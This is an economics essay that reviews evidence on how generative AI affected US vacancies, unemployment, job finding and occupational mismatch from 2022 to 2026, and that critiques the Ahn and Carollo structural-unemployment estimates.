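Frey and Osborne's scores reflect what computers could not yet do in the mid-2010s. They put the probability of automation at 0.09 for software developers, 0.06 for editors and 0.04 for writers. In the preprint, long-term unemployment falls in all three occupations, by 38 per cent among editors. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, describe how AI has since reduced the obstacles behind these low scores, above all in creative work. They also found that employment grew more slowly or fell more between 2019 and 2024 in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated as risky than in those rated safe. The old scores therefore had some predictive value, though the period includes the pandemic.

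Assuming a fixed number of jobs is harder to defend for a technology that can do many kinds of work at once. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70 per cent of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. When it cost the same as a human worker, unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points without any dismissals, because employers hired fewer people. The rise was smaller with cheaper AI because firms expanded. In Fofanah's simulation, the number of people who lose work depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues set that number in advance.

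*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory and evidence, places AI exposure on a network of occupations that share work activities. It warns that heavy job losses in key clusters could cut the routes by which people move between occupations. The simulation cannot show this because it never removes links between occupations. A displaced programmer in the simulation would still have the routes that programmers took between 2010 and 2017, even if AI had closed off the junior posts those routes led to.

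## Generative AI and the American labour market, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after American vacancies peaked. Firms adopted generative AI while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and technology companies were reversing their rapid hiring during the pandemic. Any effect of AI on the Beveridge curve therefore coincided with an ordinary slowdown.

Vacancies kept falling for three more years. The vacancy rate reached a low of 4.0 per cent in December 2025, according to Irwin (2026) in *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields*. It was back at 4.6 per cent in October 2026, its highest since May 2024. Unemployment reached a four-year high of 4.6 per cent in November 2025 (Roytburg, 2025). A year later it was 4.0 per cent, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

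Employ America's *Labor Market Recap November 2025* (2025) compares the official figures with 2019, when the vacancy rate averaged 4.5 per cent. The table adds the unemployment rate that Figura and Waller's formula implies at each vacancy rate, assuming σ is 0.38 and the curve passes through the 2019 averages. For March 2022 it uses Irwin's figure of 7.5 per cent instead of the 7.4 per cent in older sources.

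| | Vacancy rate | Unemployment rate | Unemployment on the 2019 curve | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 average | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0 |
| March 2022 | 7.5% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| Mid-2024 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
| Late 2025 | 4.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| October 2026 | 4.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.4 |

In October 2026 the economy was still slightly outside its old Beveridge curve, but closer to it than at the vacancy peak and much closer than in April 2010, when Ghayad measured a gap of 3 points. Differences of 0.2 between rows mean little, because the monthly surveys are not that accurate. There has been no large outward shift since generative AI spread, but a small one could be hidden if other causes of the post-pandemic gap were fading at the same time.

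The fall in unemployment during 2026 also made the labour market look stronger than it was. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year to November. In a labour force of about 170 million, that would cut the rate from 4.6 to 4.0 per cent if everyone who left had been unemployed. Many were probably retiring or leaving the country, so this is an upper limit. But employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent.

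Employers have hired and laid off unusually few workers in these years. In an average month of 2019 they hired 3.9 per cent of their workforce and laid off 1.2 per cent. In October 2026 they hired 3.4 per cent and laid off 1.0 per cent. They made about 15 per cent fewer hires per vacancy than in 2019, partly because fewer people were quitting one job for another. Fewer layoffs alone would have moved the Beveridge curve inward, so slower hiring must account for the remaining gap.

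### Which jobs are exposed to AI

To find AI's part in this, economists first have to decide which jobs it affects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) mainly use scores by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Eloundou's team took the tasks listed for each occupation in a government database and used GPT-4 to rate whether access to a language model, with suitable software around it, would at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. An occupation's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this test, with core tasks counting double. Computer programmers score 0.95, accountants 0.56, registered nurses 0.38, cooks 0.09 and janitors zero.

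A high score does not mean that AI replaces people, because a firm whose lawyers can draft contracts in half the time may employ fewer lawyers or sell more contracts. Ahn and Carollo therefore add a measure of adoption, the share of job adverts in each industry that ask for skills in AI or machine learning. The share was 6.2 per cent in computer services, 3.0 in banking, 0.8 in hospitals and 0.2 in restaurants. They measure it by industry because AI often replaces different workers from those who install it, as when a firm hires engineers to build a chatbot that does the work of its customer service staff. Some adverts mention AI only to warn applicants that software will read their CVs, but the measure agrees fairly well with a Census Bureau survey of firms.

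In this classification, an occupation or industry has "high" exposure to AI if it is above the 2025 average. This threshold is so low that half the labour force counts as highly exposed, including hospital nurses. The groups therefore measure AI's effect on office work in general better than its effect on the few occupations it could largely take over.

### Slower to find work, no faster to lose it

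Unemployment rose by about 0.7 points between November 2022 and May 2026. Ahn and Carollo found that it rose most among workers who were high on both measures:

| Exposure and adoption | Examples | Share of labour force | Rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Software developers, lawyers, accountants | 24% | Just under 1 |
| High exposure, low adoption | Hospital nurses, construction managers | 27% | About 0.5 |
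| Low exposure, high adoption | Car assemblers, power-line installers | 6% | Slightly negative |
| Both low | Waiters, carpenters, lorry drivers | 43% | 0.4 |

Unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points among the 4 per cent of the labour force most exposed to generative AI, those with at least 75 per cent of their tasks exposed. Waiters and builders usually suffer more than office workers in a slowdown, so the reversal of this pattern is good evidence that something specific to office work was involved.

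The share of employed people who became unemployed each month changed about equally in all four groups, so a wave of layoffs does not explain the differences between them. Highly exposed workers took longer to find new work and switched employers less often. From about 2025, the most exposed workers also became more likely than others to report new activities within the same job. This fits a New York Fed survey, which Ahn and Carollo cite, in which firms were more likely to retrain exposed workers than to lay them off.

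Pay growth has followed a similar pattern. Before 2023, pay grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. Since then, the difference has been about 0.4 points. Demand for exposed workers seems to have weakened, but not enough for their pay growth to fall below that of less exposed workers.

If unemployment in the two highly exposed groups had risen by only 0.4 points, as it did for workers who were low on both measures, the national rate would be about 0.16 points lower. This crude estimate of AI's effect is too high if something else, such as the end of the pandemic technology boom, reduced demand for office work, and too low if displaced office workers are competing for other people's jobs, as they did for electricians' jobs in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' simulation.

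Two regional Federal Reserve banks also found that the change was in hiring. The Cleveland Fed's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) shows that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster.

*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, a Richmond Fed paper by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), sorts people by how firmly they are attached to work. The job-finding rate for people who are almost always employed, just over half of the population, fell by 13 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025. It fell by only 2 points for a smaller group who want work just as much but are often unemployed. In the Great Recession the rates fell by 19 and 10 points respectively,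 so a gap this wide is new. The gap is widest among people in occupations exposed to AI.

However, workers in occupations highly exposed to AI are too few to explain most of the slowdown. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the fall since July 2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment to workers in less exposed occupations, and at most a third to workers in highly exposed ones. It concludes that weak demand across the economy mattered more than AI.

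The exposure scores come from work by Michael Webb that predates ChatGPT and compares occupations' tasks with AI patents. Some office workers whose tasks chatbots can do may therefore be in the less exposed half, which would make the estimate of AI's share too low. I still expect the main result to hold, since carpenters and waiters also took longer to find work.

All three studies assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. The Dallas Fed avoids this method because a computer science graduate who can't find work as a programmer would be counted under her previous job, perhaps as a waitress. The method therefore misses some of the harm to newcomers and may attribute it to occupations that AI hardly affects.

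Remote work is a rival explanation, because most of the jobs AI can do can also be done from home. Ahn and Carollo try to separate the two by adding telework to their equations. Their estimate that telework raises the monthly chance of finding a job by 73 percentage points is not believable. About 27 per cent of unemployed people find work in a month, so 73 points (100 minus 27) is the estimate to expect if the survey recorded telework only for people who had already found a job. Their comparison probably does not separate AI from remote work at all.

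### Vacancies by occupation

Slower job finding could mean fewer vacancies or worse matching, so Ahn and Carollo also estimated labour market tightness. They divided each industry's JOLTS vacancies among occupations according to each occupation's share of the industry's online adverts in Lightcast's data. Adverts reflect shifts in demand better than existing staff numbers do.

One study divided the unemployed among occupations according to where unemployed people had found work over the previous 12 months. If firms stop hiring programmers, few unemployed people move into programming, so few are counted as looking for programming jobs, and the market for programmers seems tighter than it is. The study reports that sorting people by their last job gives essentially the same picture, so this flaw does not seem to drive the result.

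Since 2023, labour market tightness (vacancies per job seeker) has stayed below its pre-pandemic level for workers highly exposed to AI, especially where adoption is also high. For less exposed workers, it has roughly returned to that level. Exposed occupations still have tighter labour markets than others, as they did before the pandemic. But the gap has narrowed as their vacancies fell, whether because of AI or something else.

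### From job finding to structural unemployment

Ahn and Carollo then estimate how much structural unemployment AI has added. They start from Jackman and Roper's measure, the movers index multiplied by unemployment, and rewrite it in three steps:

- An occupation's share of vacancies divided by its share of the unemployed equals its tightness relative to the average. The movers index is therefore half the average relative gap in tightness, weighting each occupation by its unemployed.
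- In the matching function, the job-finding rate is matching efficiency × tightness^σ. If efficiency is the same everywhere, a small percentage gap in tightness equals the percentage gap in job finding divided by σ.
- If job-finding rates follow a bell curve, the average gap is about 0.8 times their standard deviation.

Together these give

structural unemployment ≈ 0.4 × unemployment × standard deviation of job-finding rates ÷ (σ × average job-finding rate)

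The standard deviation is calculated from each unemployed person's monthly chance of finding work, as predicted from AI exposure, adoption, labour-market tightness, age, sex and education. AI's contribution is the amount by which this spread shrinks when the AI terms are removed. That contribution grew by 0.8 percentage points between the end of 2022 and May 2026. With unemployment at 4 per cent, an average job-finding rate of 0.3 and σ at 0.3, this growth raises structural unemployment by 0.4 × 4 × 0.008 ÷ 0.09, or 0.14 points. With σ at 0.5, the rise is 0.09 points.

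The algebra is sound, but the formula's inputs are a problem. In the example with one vacancy for machinists and four for nurses, the formula gives 4.0 people who would have to move, and the exact number is 4.1.

The number of people who would have to move differs from the unemployment that mismatch causes, which was only 2.1 in that example. An increase of 0.14 by this definition probably means a smaller increase in the unemployment rate.

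The second step is more damaging because it assumes one matching efficiency for everyone. Ahn and Carollo say in a footnote that efficiency is lower for highly exposed workers, who find jobs more slowly even though they have more vacancies to choose from. This can reverse the answer. Suppose equal numbers of unemployed people want office work and manual work. Offices have two vacancies per job seeker and an efficiency of 0.20, while manual employers have one vacancy per job seeker and an efficiency of 0.38. Under the square-root formula, 28 per cent of the office group and 38 per cent of the manual group find work each month. If AI then cuts office vacancies to 1.5 per job seeker, the office group's rate falls to 24 per cent.

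| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in job-finding rates (points) | 10 | 14 |
| Movers index, from job-finding rates | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Movers index, from vacancies | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Mismatch has fallen, even though office workers are worse off and nobody else is better off. Under Ahn and Carollo's method, it would appear to have risen.

The timing is also a problem, because they estimated their equation on 2023–26 data and applied the coefficients to every year since 2012. Exposure scores are fixed, while adoption rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, so more adverts mentioning AI can widen the predicted spread even if nobody's chance of finding work has changed. The coefficients also reflect older differences between workers. In 2023–26, workers high on both measures were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a job in a given month than workers low on both, after adjusting for age, education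 and other characteristics. The unadjusted gap averaged 5.6 points over 2012–26, so much of the difference probably existed before ChatGPT.

Their second estimate avoids these steps. They separated each group's monthly rates of job loss and job finding into a trend and a cycle, leaving out the pandemic, and calculated the unemployment rate that the trends imply. For example, workers high on both measures lose jobs at an average rate of 0.7 per cent a month and find them at 22.9 per cent, which implies an unemployment rate of 3.0 per cent. If their job-finding rate fell to 20 per cent, the implied unemployment rate would rise to 3.4 per cent. Since this group is about a quarter of the labour force, that would add 0.1 percentage points to the national rate.

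By this method, the trend rate rose by about 0.2 points between the end of 2022 and mid-2026, and the two highly exposed groups contributed 0.17 points of that rise. The method's weak point is the three-year length that Ahn and Carollo set for the cycle. Vacancies fell for almost four years after March 2022, so the method may have counted part of a long but ordinary slowdown as a change in the trend. Ahn and Carollo stress that the margin of error is wide.

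The 0.2 also does not quite fit the usual definition of structural unemployment, which is unemployment that more spending could not remove without raising inflation. Ahn and Carollo did not use inflation because the pandemic years make it too hard to interpret. They found that job finding among the most exposed had begun to recover in the first half of 2026, which would be surprising if the loss were permanent.

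### Why mismatch fell

Elsie Peng and Ronnie Walker, economists at Goldman Sachs, measured mismatch between occupations directly, using Lazear and Spletzer's version of the movers index. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, reports that they found the index had fallen from a peak in 2022 to slightly below its pre-pandemic level.

Peng and Walker argue that AI arrived at a lucky time. The occupations where it most easily replaces people, such as information clerks, secretaries and sales representatives, had some of the worst staff shortages in 2022, so fewer vacancies there brought demand closer to supply. Occupations one standard deviation more exposed to replacement had 12 per cent fewer vacancies relative to 2019. Peng and Walker expect the next stage to be harder because those shortages are gone.

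On the same day, the New York Fed published an analysis that found little link between AI exposure and the fall in job adverts. Adverts for highly exposed jobs had started to fall before ChatGPT existed, which is a serious objection to blaming AI for the whole fall. Interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, are the obvious alternative explanation. But the timing does not rule out an effect of AI after ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed also used one overall score for exposure, while Peng and Walker separated AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them. If AI reduces demand for secretaries and raises it for engineers, an overall score could show no effect.

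Mismatch fell regardless of who is right about this. Ahn and Carollo's tightness figures also suggest a fall, because the exposed occupations that lost vacancies were the ones with the most vacancies per job seeker. Mismatch between occupations therefore cannot explain why unemployment was higher in 2026 than in 2019. Mismatch within occupations still could, for example if employers want experienced programmers but the job seekers are graduates.

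### Jobs that firms did not fill

The clearest sign of AI is in jobs that were never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research and advocacy groups. White-collar employment was about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. It had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to slow hiring rather than layoffs, and names interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

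Most people who would have had the missing 1.5 million jobs must be doing other work, studying or outside the labour force. If all 1.5 million were unemployed, they would add almost 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which is more than it rose between November 2022 and May 2026.

Young people should be the most affected, since a firm that hires less mainly affects people who do not yet work there. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed elsewhere. Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to find that the employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs had widened to 19 per cent. Smith (2026), in the Dallas Fed's *AI plays a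 role in weak labor market for college graduates*, also concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it does more efficiently.

Yet these people are hard to find among the unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but were not searching, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

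When a graduate cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in programming is lower but unemployment is not higher. The Dallas Fed calculated that even if every job lost by young workers in the most exposed occupations had added one unemployed person, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. The harm to these graduates is probably mostly lower pay and lost experience, which the Beveridge curve does not measure.

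Long spells out of work are a warning sign, however. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, but that the long-term unemployed make up a larger share of job seekers than before the pandemic in most age and education groups. Graduates are still under-represented among the long-term unemployed, though less than they were. If employers avoid people who have been out of work for months, as Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo found after the Great Recession, slow hiring could have lasting effects even where its original cause fades.

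### Hospitals, kitchens and building sites

If AI moves demand toward work it cannot do, vacancies should increase there. Lichtenberg reports about 300,000 more vacancies than in 2019 in fields that need people on site, such as health care, food preparation and maintenance, and about 450,000 fewer in office work. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) gives the national total, so each change is only around 5 per cent of all vacancies. Even if the unemployed had not adjusted at all, a change of this size could shift the movers index by only about 0.05.

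Some of these vacancies are much easier for former office clerks to fill than others. A clerk can start in a restaurant kitchen within weeks, so if the kitchen cannot find staff, pay and hours are the likely reasons. Nursing requires a licence, and repairing heating and cooling systems takes training, so vacancies in these jobs best fit the idea of a skill shortage.

Employment figures give some support to the idea that demand is shifting from work exposed to AI to work that is not. In November 2026 health care added 17,000 jobs, fewer than in previous months, while total employment fell. Construction added 8,000 and manufacturing 13,000, which Rainey links partly to investment in AI. Building and equipping data centres takes a lot of manual work, so AI raises demand for some trades while it reduces hiring in offices. But leisure and hospitality, where jobs such as waiting tables are not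 exposed to AI, lost 31,000 jobs in the same month, so the shift is not uniform.

Wage growth is not evidence of a general shortage either. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year to November, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, quoted by Rainey, called the November report "awesomely strong" because so few people were left to hire, but if employers were competing for the last available workers, pay should at least have kept up with prices. Average pay cannot rule out shortages of particular workers, such as nurses or electricians, just as it could not after 2010.

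In the autumn, vacancies rose instead in the industries more exposed to AI. Irwin reports that from September to October they rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The total rose by only 214,000, so vacancies in all other industries together fell. Monthly figures for single industries are volatile, and the hiring rate did not change. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings rate little changed at 4.5 percent in September 2026* (2026) shows that the openings rate had barely moved a month earlier. But the rise fits the recovery in job finding that Ahn and Carollo saw in the first half of the year. They suggest that firms had been holding back until they knew better what AI could do.

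### What interest rates can do

In February 2026 Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, told a conference of business economists that AI might be bringing the biggest reorganisation of work in generations. According to Market Realist, she warned that jobs could disappear before new ones replaced them, raising unemployment and lowering labour force participation. The Fed might then be unable to respond without risking more inflation, even while productivity was growing. Kocherlakota made a similar argument about construction workers in 2010.

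Cook described a risk, whereas Kocherlakota thought mismatch already accounted for about 3 points of unemployment. Estimates of AI's contribution so far are between 0.1 and 0.2 points, and the higher ones may include some of the effect of the ordinary slowdown. If Borovičková and Macaluso are right, most of the fall in job finding came from weak demand, which lower interest rates can help with.

AI's possible effect on participation deserves more attention than it has had. If people whom AI displaces stop looking for work, unemployment falls and the Beveridge curve moves inward, which looks like an improvement. The labour force did shrink by 1 million in the year to November 2026, though nobody has shown that AI was the reason. Whatever the cause of slow hiring, the Fed has little room to cut rates with inflation at 3.7 per cent. That inflation does not prove there is a skill shortage, because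 pay was rising more slowly than prices.
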